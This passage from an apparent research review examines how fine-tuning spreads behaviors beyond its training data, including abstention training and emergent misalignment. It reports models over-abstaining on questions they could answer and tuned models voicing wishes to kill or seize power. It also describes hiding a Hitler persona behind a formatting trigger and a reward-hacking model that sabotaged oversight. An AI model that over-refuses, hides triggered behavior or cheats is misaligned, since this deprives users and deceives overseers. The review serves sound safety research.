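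| With relabeling: accuracy on those questions | 61.8% | 61.8% |

At early stopping, wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, a loss of roughly one in six. Random abstention would have left accuracy on the answered questions near 43%, so the model had a usable signal of which questions it would get wrong.

Without relabeling, accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the equation

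accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown demonstrations the model has learned, each as a share of the dataset. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points. The damage also reached seven types of question that were absent from the training data, where the coefficient of *u* was −3.0. Learning unfamiliar answers to "Where is X located?" made the model less accurate on "Who founded Y?". The researchers think it had picked up a general habit of giving answers without any basis in what it knew.

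The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.86 on familiar question types and 0.95 on new ones, but it explains the results only after the fact, because *k* and *u* come from the training run itself. The relabeling test covered only familiar question types and one model. The experiment therefore shows that the habit of making things up spreads, but it doesn't show how far saying "I don't know" spreads.

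### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the base models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did. They kept the features that separated the two groups well in all four categories.

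The best feature for known entities was active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features came from the base model, but steering with them also changed the chat model's behavior. With the unknown-entity feature strengthened, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

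Part of the effect works through attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Certain heads that normally retrieve facts from the entity's name attended to the name less when the unknown-entity feature was strong. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma's developers included examples of abstention in the chat model's fine-tuning data. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggested that this training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. If so, abstention would be a clear case of selection in which the underlying feature is known.

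### Does the model use the feature without steering?

Steering shows that a feature can change behavior, but the model may not rely on that feature in normal use. Che and Li (2026) tested whether it does in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the smaller Gemma chat model. They first confirmed that the two features distinguish known entities from unknown ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. They also reproduced the steering result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the model abstained 132 times without steering and 316 times with it.

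Steering pushed the unknown-entity feature to about 118, compared with a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on unedited questions. When Che and Li set the feature to 15.5, which is high but within the normal range, the number of abstentions on another 400 questions rose only from 148 to 154, a change that could easily be chance. Setting it to about 118 at the same single token raised the number to 196.

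They also swapped feature values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was distinguishable from zero. The method can detect larger effects. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement accounted for about 95% of the difference in both directions.

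Che and Li conclude that a feature that tracks a concept and can steer a behavior is not necessarily one the model uses. Their result doesn't rule out that the model uses these features, since it may carry the same information at other tokens or in other directions. A broader direction, the average difference in activations between unknown and known entities, had larger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

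The base model contains information about which entities it can recall facts about, and the fine-tuned model's abstention depends partly on such information. The evidence that chat training reused these two features is much weaker. A forecaster doesn't necessarily need this to be true, because a feature that only tracks what the model can recall can still serve as a predictor.

### The gray zone

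Even a real signal will be unclear for some questions. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, measured this before any abstention training. They asked a model 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts this outcome from the activations **x** at the question's last token. The probe's boundary is the set of points where **w**·**x** + *b* = 0, and the distance of a question from it is

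*d* = |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖.

The probe was usually right about whether the model could answer questions far from the boundary. For the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, its AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance. The researchers call this region the gray zone.

Standard abstention training still uses these questions. If a model guesses correctly on one but fails on a very similar one, the demonstrations teach it to answer the first and abstain on the second. An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, instead keeps only the quarter of training questions farthest from the boundary and uses the probe's prediction to decide which of them to relabel.

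They scored the trained models on reliability, which combines two scores. The first is high if the model answers the questions it knows and its answers are correct. The second is high if it abstains on the questions it doesn't know and rarely on others. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't do well by always answering or always abstaining. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, trained only on TriviaQA. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, is the out-of-domain test.

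| Training questions used | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Random selection, sorted by whether the model's answer was right | 75.0 | 58.7 |

The ordering supports the idea of a gray zone, though the gains are only a few points. Asking each question ten times and dropping those with mixed results gives about half the improvement without looking at activations. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1, so being too selective hurts.

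A forecaster could have predicted this failure, because the probe needs only the model from before abstention training. The probe identifies the questions whose labels will be least reliable, and the table shows that training on those questions gives worse results. The table compares training sets, so it is only indirect evidence about the trained model's own mistakes. But a model seems unlikely to learn to separate questions that its activations barely separate, unless training changes those activations a great deal.

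### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Training a model to abstain on trivia can also make it abstain more often on questions that have no correct answer. An and colleagues also tested their models on such questions. When a prompt encouraged it to abstain, Llama3-8B-Instruct did so on 49.8% of questions with false premises. After R-Tuning, the standard method of relabeling the questions a model gets wrong, it abstained on 91.8%, although its training data consisted of ordinary trivia.

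A model that abstained on nearly everything would score just as well on this test, so the score alone does not show success. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model passages that contained the answer to each question. Without abstention training, it answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. After training with GeoDe, it answered 51.5% correctly and 9.2% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Training therefore removed about 20 points each of correct and incorrect answers. Random abstention at the same rate would have removed about 28 points of correct answers and 11 of incorrect ones, so the model still had some ability to tell which answers would be wrong. But it had been trained to abstain on questions it had to answer from memory, and the abstention spread to questions it could answer by reading the passage.

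*DeclineCraft* (2026) has a similar example in its tests of whether models abstain properly when they can use both retrieved documents and what they learned in training. One fine-tuning method it evaluates, Trust-Align, teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer. The trained models followed that rule even when they could have answered from memory. Answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 44.9% for Abstain-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning without any documents. Overall, *DeclineCraft* finds that abstention training leads models to abstain correctly more often but attempt fewer answers, without improving the trade-off between the two. Part of the shift came from one method's prompt template, which made even the untrained model abstain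 more.

Activations from the untuned model can show where such errors are likely, because the tuned model will wrongly answer or wrongly decline some questions in the gray zone. They don't show which error it will make, because that depends largely on the mix of demonstrations. When An and colleagues kept the dataset at 20,000 examples and raised the share of known questions, the trained model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Developers can predict the direction of this effect from the training data alone.

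Over-abstention is also common in some of the newest commercial models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests whether models can work out how land has changed from four decades of satellite images. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer, citing a lack of evidence, in 38.8% of its runs on recognition questions, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%, mostly without having looked at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined in only 4.2%, yet it was almost as good at catching questions that really lacked evidence. It flagged the problem in 35 of its 36 runs on such questions, and the two GPT models each did so in all 36.

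In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. How often these models abstain apparently depends more on their general tendency to abstain than on whether a correct answer is available. The models were finished products, so the results can't show how much of the problem comes from abstention training.

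### Losing abstention in later fine-tuning

A model can also lose the ability to abstain when developers fine-tune it for another purpose. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two assistants that abstained properly, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and taught them new facts from two fictional datasets and from 2025 news stories. They then asked the models unrelated questions that no model should be able to answer. With full fine-tuning, abstention fell to 0% in both models on all three datasets.

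In one case, the researchers asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended. The original Llama model said it had no information about such an announcement. After LoRA training on fictional facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

None of the new facts concerned abstention. As with PaLM 2-S, the model learned to answer without a basis from demonstrations that were true but unfamiliar to it, and here the effect was nearly total. Even with R-Tuning added, abstention ended up between 0% and 19%. Mixing other data into the training preserved more abstention, between 49% and 81%.

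The activations changed along with the behavior. Before fine-tuning, a two-dimensional plot of the activations clearly separated facts the model knew from fictional ones. After full fine-tuning, the groups overlapped, even for fictional facts the model had never seen. Shen and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption, that abstention can't change much unless the final activations on unknown questions move a long way. The activations could still move without affecting abstention.

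The SEAT method freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also swaps the names in the training prompts for invented ones and penalizes the model for responding to these altered prompts differently from the original model. With both techniques, abstention stayed between 95% and 100%, and the models still learned the new facts. For Llama trained on one of the fictional datasets, abstention was 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the penalty alone.

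Activations alone could not have predicted this loss, because the same model, with the same initial activations and the same new facts, kept nearly all of its abstention under one training method and lost all of it under another. A forecaster would also need to know the training method. The initial separation does show that the model has a behavior that training could remove, and so which behavior to check afterward.

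### Abstention triggered by the wording of a prompt

Models sometimes abstain because of how a question is presented. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems with the answer options "True" and "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the two datasets, from 61.9% to 23.2%.

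The wording of the third option hardly mattered, since models chose it almost as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding the option to four-way multiple-choice questions had little effect.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have solved many of these problems. When they removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, the models got about 66% right. But guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false question, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so the models were probably uncertain about most, though not all, of the problems on which they abstained. Better evidence for the claim is that the models' written reasoning reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where their final answer was "Unknown".

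Instruction tuning seems partly responsible for the abstention. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the base versions, but the gap mostly closed in the two largest models. In Olmo-3-7B, adding "Unknown" as an option raised its probability in the later layers of the base model too, though less than after supervised fine-tuning. A forecaster could have noticed this tendency in the base model, but not necessarily how strong it would become. The probability of "Unknown" in the layers also barely distinguished problems on which the model abstained from those it got wrong. Asking the untuned model the same questions with and without a third option would be easier than examining its layers.

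### Questions that nobody could answer

Abstention training usually starts from facts that a model happens not to know. A user may also ask what dose of a drug to give a dog without mentioning its weight, and then no amount of knowledge is enough. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They distinguish six situations:

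- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks necessary information;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share ranged from nearly 100% on a dataset of questions nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. An automated judge decided what counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

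Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention through the post-training of Tülu 3, a Llama-based model with public checkpoints from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on preference data, which marks one response to a prompt as better than another, increased abstention in most of the six situations. But when the context lacked information, the model abstained less than the base model did, with the sharpest drop during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with missing information. If so, developers could have foreseen the problem by reading the data.

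Training on reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the assistants from which they were made. One was s1.1, from the same project as the s1 model trained on 1,000 worked solutions, and the other was a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Abstention fell even on math problems with missing information, where the models often made up the missing numbers. Their reasoning sometimes included expressions of doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. For s1.1, a small set of demonstrations that improved problem-solving also weakened abstention, which the demonstrations did not address.

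These models are now old. Papers on newer training methods, such as *TIAR* (2026) and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), still use AbstentionBench, but more recent comparisons of leading models use other tests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models an image and a robot instruction they should have declined to carry out. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the time. On average, the models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in 2.6% when it could refer to several objects. Size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, and more reasoning again led to less abstention. The effect of reasoning may depend on what the training rewards, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the opposite effect when training favors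 efficient reasoning.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found suggest why abstention might not carry over between such situations. These features respond to unfamiliar names, and the question about the dog contains none. Finding only these features in an untuned model would give no reason to expect that training on unfamiliar names would also teach the model to abstain when a weight is missing. To forecast this transfer, researchers would have to check, for each kind of unanswerable question, whether the untuned model's activations differ from those for similar answerable questions, and whether they differ in the same direction as for unfamiliar names.

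## Narrow examples that change a model's whole character

Fine-tuning can spread a demonstrated behavior, such as abstention, too far, and it can also bring out behavior that no demonstration showed. In the best-known experiments, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code generated statements about wanting to harm people, and a model fine-tuned to give old names for birds generated text that presented the telegraph as a recent invention.

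### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. On unrelated questions, the tuned model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world. They used the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed examples. Before publishing, they asked experts to predict the results, and few foresaw anything like them.

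*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two control datasets did not produce the effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code presented as educational. The second is more informative because its code was also insecure, and the main difference was the apparent reason for writing it. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions.

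The size of the effect depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterward because they showed interesting behavior, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, therefore built a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, because almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training a little. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued "end the friendship", and the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun.

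GPT-4o still showed the effect, with misalignment rising by 13 percentage points on the new test and by 23 on a test of deception. The effect was much less reliable in open models. Of the 12 tested, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in just one run, although the two runs differed only in their random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples.

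Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the coding runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Those checkpoints could have had a small, undetected effect, but the coding skill and the wider change seem at least partly separable. When the models were trained on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and stopping early could not prevent it in any run while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training reduces the spread of a persona mainly by weakening it within the training domain.

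### Bad advice

Among open models, the original study found the clearest effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only 6% of its answers were misaligned and 33% were incoherent. The standard chat version was not affected. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with harmful answers to innocent questions about medicine, extreme sports or personal finance. After training on one of these topics, the chat version gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 18% to 39% of the time, and less than 1% of its answers were incoherent.

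All nine models tested, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, became misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, though Google's Gemma models were less affected. A very small change to the weights could also cause misalignment. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 LoRA update to a single matrix produced misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Most of the misaligned answers were unrelated to the training topic. After training on extreme sports, for example, 90% of them were not about sport.

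Schreiber and Goldstein also found that training on advice caused misalignment more reliably than training on code. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on their test. This is probably because advice resembles the test questions more than code does. Both are in conversational English, and some of the test questions concern people's safety.

A reader raises this objection in a comment on the post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, arguing that the two sets of results together show how hard it is for misalignment to spread from code to conversation. The reader notes that on the questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code GPT-4o was misaligned 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a jailbroken GPT-4o, one that no longer refused harmful requests. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reply that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advising users to murder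 their husbands is already a large jump. Their experiments show that misalignment spreads across topics, but provide much less evidence that it spreads across formats, because the training examples and the test questions were both ordinary chat.

### One character or several?

If fine-tuning gave the model a single malicious character, its descriptions of itself should match its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and six fine-tuning datasets. They asked each tuned model 350 questions, ten times each, and recorded how many questions received at least one harmful answer. They also asked each model 150 times whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system.

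| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The harm figures look high because they count the worst of ten attempts. A model that had a 10% chance of answering each question harmfully on any attempt would also reach 65%. The self-descriptions are more striking, because the models trained on security and legal advice identified with the aligned system every time even though they were among the most harmful.

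The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned, so training could plausibly move a model along one without the other.

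Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found another kind of damage when they had models from four families answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers clustered at the ends of the scale, as if the models could no longer play a character with moderate views. A forecast that a model will "become a villain" may therefore predict its advice correctly but get much of its other behavior wrong, including how it answers when asked whether it is safe.

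### Bird names and biographical facts

Harmless demonstrations can also have such effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the prompt asked for a bird species and the response gave a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through this data, the model behaved in other contexts as if it were living in that century, an effect they call "weird generalization". When asked how many states the US had, it said 38, which was last true in 1889.

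Two similar datasets also changed the model's behavior broadly. After learning the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When it was trained to name only Israeli dishes, its answers to political questions became partisan in Israel's favor. This training made features related to Israel in general more active, but not features for Israeli food, which suggests that the model learned something broader than the topic of the demonstrations.

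Another dataset consisted of 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as liking Wagner's music. No single fact identified him, but a model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. Berczi, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* and asked the model for details such as its name and its mother's name. The answers matched Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five.

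These rates mainly measure how well the model learned the persona in domain, because the training facts covered subjects such as his place of birth and the test asked for the town. The model's answers to unrelated questions also became misaligned, which is better evidence of broad generalization.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues also hid the persona by giving the biographical examples distinctive formatting and mixing them with ordinary examples of good behavior, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt had that formatting, so testing the model on prompts without it would not have revealed the persona.

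In another experiment, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appeared in the training data. The researchers trained the model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. It must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

An experiment with US presidents produced the most troublesome result for forecasting. The model learned to answer as a particular president when a string of digits contained that president's number, and the researchers then tested it on presidents they had left out of training. It succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the new presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the training data, although the training loss did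 not change to match. The same model, data and settings can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, so a forecast based on these alone can give at best a probability.

The researchers suggest that a general nineteenth-century persona is simpler for the model to learn than one that appears only when the subject is birds. They present this as an explanation after the fact and doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

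### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning, as well as the behavior that the experiments so far compare. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, as well as on secure and insecure code, and tested each copy with 44 prompts. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

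Training on wrong answers in any of the eight areas made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When OpenAI asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the reverse in a variation on their medical data, where advice to eat a rusty nail caused more misalignment than merely incorrect advice about iron supplements. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because OpenAI's grader counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

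Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model received only a score that rewarded bad answers, with no examples to imitate. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the malicious behavior probably came from something the model already had. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

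To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder. They had trained it on the model's activations on pretraining text, in the hope that the features behind the spread already existed by then. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run the original and tuned models on the 44 test prompts, and measure how much each feature's average activation changes.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most across the misaligned models.
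3. Steer with each of these features, and keep the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The steering had to be weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate each of the ten features most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The strongest of the ten was the toxic-persona feature. Adding its direction made the original model malicious. Subtracting it made the misaligned models less misaligned, almost completely restoring the one trained on insecure code but only partly restoring the one trained on bad legal information. The evidence that the model uses this feature is better than the evidence for the unfamiliar-name feature in the abstention experiments, because subtracting the toxic-persona direction reduced a behavior that fine-tuning had produced.

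Even so, the toxic-persona feature explains only part of the bad behavior. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and steering with different features led to different kinds of bad behavior. The toxic-persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. None of the tuned models matched the pattern produced by any single feature. Different datasets seem to activate different combinations of features, which fits the mixed results on self-description.

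### Recovery and diagnosis

The change was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that correct health advice worked almost as well as the 120 examples of secure code, lowering the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each. In a broader test, though, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A few good examples from another topic can apparently suppress the wider persona without undoing the habit of writing insecure code.

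Mixing good and bad examples from the start gave less consistent protection. With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other researchers object that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experiments should mix in benign data. Adding benign data does weaken the effect, but the amount needed to prevent misalignment depends on the topic, and the model still learned the hidden Hitler persona from a dataset that was 97% benign.

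The toxic-persona feature is most useful for diagnosis. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, and a single prompt was enough to measure the increase. But this test was easier than it appears, because the researchers chose the feature partly for how much its activity increased in some of the same misaligned models.

The feature was also a warning sign in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, meaning it did not misbehave on any of the 44 prompts. But the feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight.

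All of these measurements require a fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues also ranked features by their activity on the training data, without the test prompts, and the toxic-persona feature was still among the top 100. A developer might therefore find the feature without first knowing which bad behavior to test for, but the ranking requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), traces misalignment back to training examples and selects features with the same kind of comparison. It takes the 200 features that increase most in each area, then picks relevant ones by hand, favoring those that researchers already associate with toxicity, deception or sarcasm.

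### Character that weakens outside chat

Some developers train a model's character deliberately. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues (2025) gave three small assistant models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. For each persona, they wrote a list of principles, trained the model to prefer responses that followed them, and then fine-tuned it on text in which the model reflected on its own character. *Side Effects of Character Training* finds that most models trained in roughly this way acquire the intended values.

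A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Character-Trained Models Can Struggle to Generalise*, tested whether ten of these personas carried over from chat to agentic tasks. The models received a long system prompt describing software tools, called the tools in a loop and finally sent an email. A classifier then predicted the persona from the body of the email alone.

The results are macro-F1 scores. For each persona, the score combines how many of its examples the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right, and these scores are then averaged over the personas. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.09. The three models scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in chat, but between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails. The original assistants, without character training, scored near chance on the emails, so some character carried over, though much more for some personas than for others.

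The classifier had learned to recognize personas from chat responses, so part of the drop could be its failure to recognize them in emails. But in a follow-up experiment, it recognized the personas much better when the models drafted an email without the tools and their accompanying instructions, which makes this a less likely explanation for most of the drop. The agentic setting therefore caused most of the drop, and writing an email caused a smaller part.

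Training aimed at a model's whole character had less reach than 6,000 pieces of bad car advice, but the character was tested in a new format, while the bad advice only had to spread to new topics within chat. Insecure code, which had to spread from programming to conversation, also had a weaker and less reliable effect than bad advice. A forecast of how broadly training will generalize needs to specify the format as well as the topic, because a rate measured in chat may be far too high for the same model acting as an agent.

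### Surprising effects in small models

Weird generalization has also been hard to reproduce in smaller models. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Qiu, Cloud and Roger tried nine cases from the study by Betley, Cocola and colleagues on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also built datasets for 50 historical figures and ten broad personas. None of these produced a change that a person could not have predicted.

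Some of the datasets did change the models. After training on the old German names of cities, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and gave "German" as the aggressor. The untuned model answered Ukraine and Russia. The researchers didn't count this as surprising, because the city names already suggest the Second World War. They suspect their models were too small, but they also had limited time, so their failure to produce a surprising change is only weak evidence that small models don't generalize this way.

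Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 examples that would produce one of eight behaviors, including a nineteenth-century persona. In one method, a language model wrote datasets from short descriptions, and the researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. They then started the next round from the most successful descriptions.

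The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 of them still raised the target behavior above its original rate when a stronger judge scored the responses. Both judges scored the same responses, so the second score could not rule out lucky training runs. A better check was to train five other models on the datasets, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets for the nineteenth-century persona, 85% significantly raised the persona's rate in all five models. Across all eight behaviors, the figure was 72%.

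Small models can therefore show this kind of generalization, at least when researchers search for data that works on them. But any statistically significant increase counted as a success, and many of the increases were modest. Some datasets also failed to produce the effect again when Ye and colleagues retrained the same model on them. A dataset's effect carried over to all five models 84% of the time when other language models could predict it from the examples, but only 53% of the time when none could.

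## Why a small update spreads

A linear model is enough to show how training on one topic can change the output on another. Such a model multiplies each feature of a prompt by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it computes a score for how strongly an assistant leans toward an unsafe answer:

*f*(*x*) = **w** · **φ**(*x*)

Here **φ**(*x*) is the list of feature values for prompt *x*, and **w** is the list of weights. Suppose three features measure how much the prompt asks for practical advice, how medical it is, and how much it concerns cooking. In this invented example, a medical question has the values (2, 1, 0) and a cooking question has (2, 0, 1).

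Training on the medical question moves its score toward a target *y*. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δ**w** = η (*y* − *f*(*x*)) **φ**(*x*),

where η is the learning rate. Each weight moves in proportion to the value of its feature in the training prompt, so the advice weight moves most and the cooking weight does not move at all. The score of another prompt *x*′ then changes by

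Δ*f*(*x*′) = η (*y* − *f*(*x*)) **φ**(*x*) · **φ**(*x*′).

Only the dot product at the end depends on the other prompt. The medical question's dot product with itself is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 5, and its dot product with the cooking question is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4. The cooking score therefore moves 80% as far as the medical score, although the training data contained nothing about cooking. If the advice feature were 0.5 instead of 2 in both prompts, the dot products would be 1.25 and 0.25, and the cooking score would move only 20% as far.

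The effect on elicitation rates can be more lopsided than these percentages. Suppose the score is the log-odds of an unsafe answer, and the model starts at a rate of 1% on both topics. Training that adds 6 to the medical score raises the medical rate to about 80%. The cooking rate then rises to about 55% if 80% of the score change carries over, but only to about 3% if 20% does.

Adding more medical questions with the same feature values leaves the 80% unchanged, but adding other topics raises it. If the demonstrations cover ten topics that share only the advice feature, all ten change the advice weight in the same direction, while each changes only its own topic weight. After the model has fitted all ten, about 98% of the change carries over to an eleventh topic. With the weak advice feature of 0.5, 71% carries over.

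### From feature values to gradients

The same calculation holds exactly for the last layer of a language model. If training changes only that layer's matrix, a step on one prompt changes the next-token scores on another in proportion to **h**(*x*) · **h**(*x*′), where **h** is the final activations. For a matrix in an earlier layer, the dot product of the activations is multiplied by a second dot product, which compares how the outputs on the two prompts respond to changes at that layer. Training on one prompt can therefore have little effect on another with similar activations, if the later layers use those activations differently.

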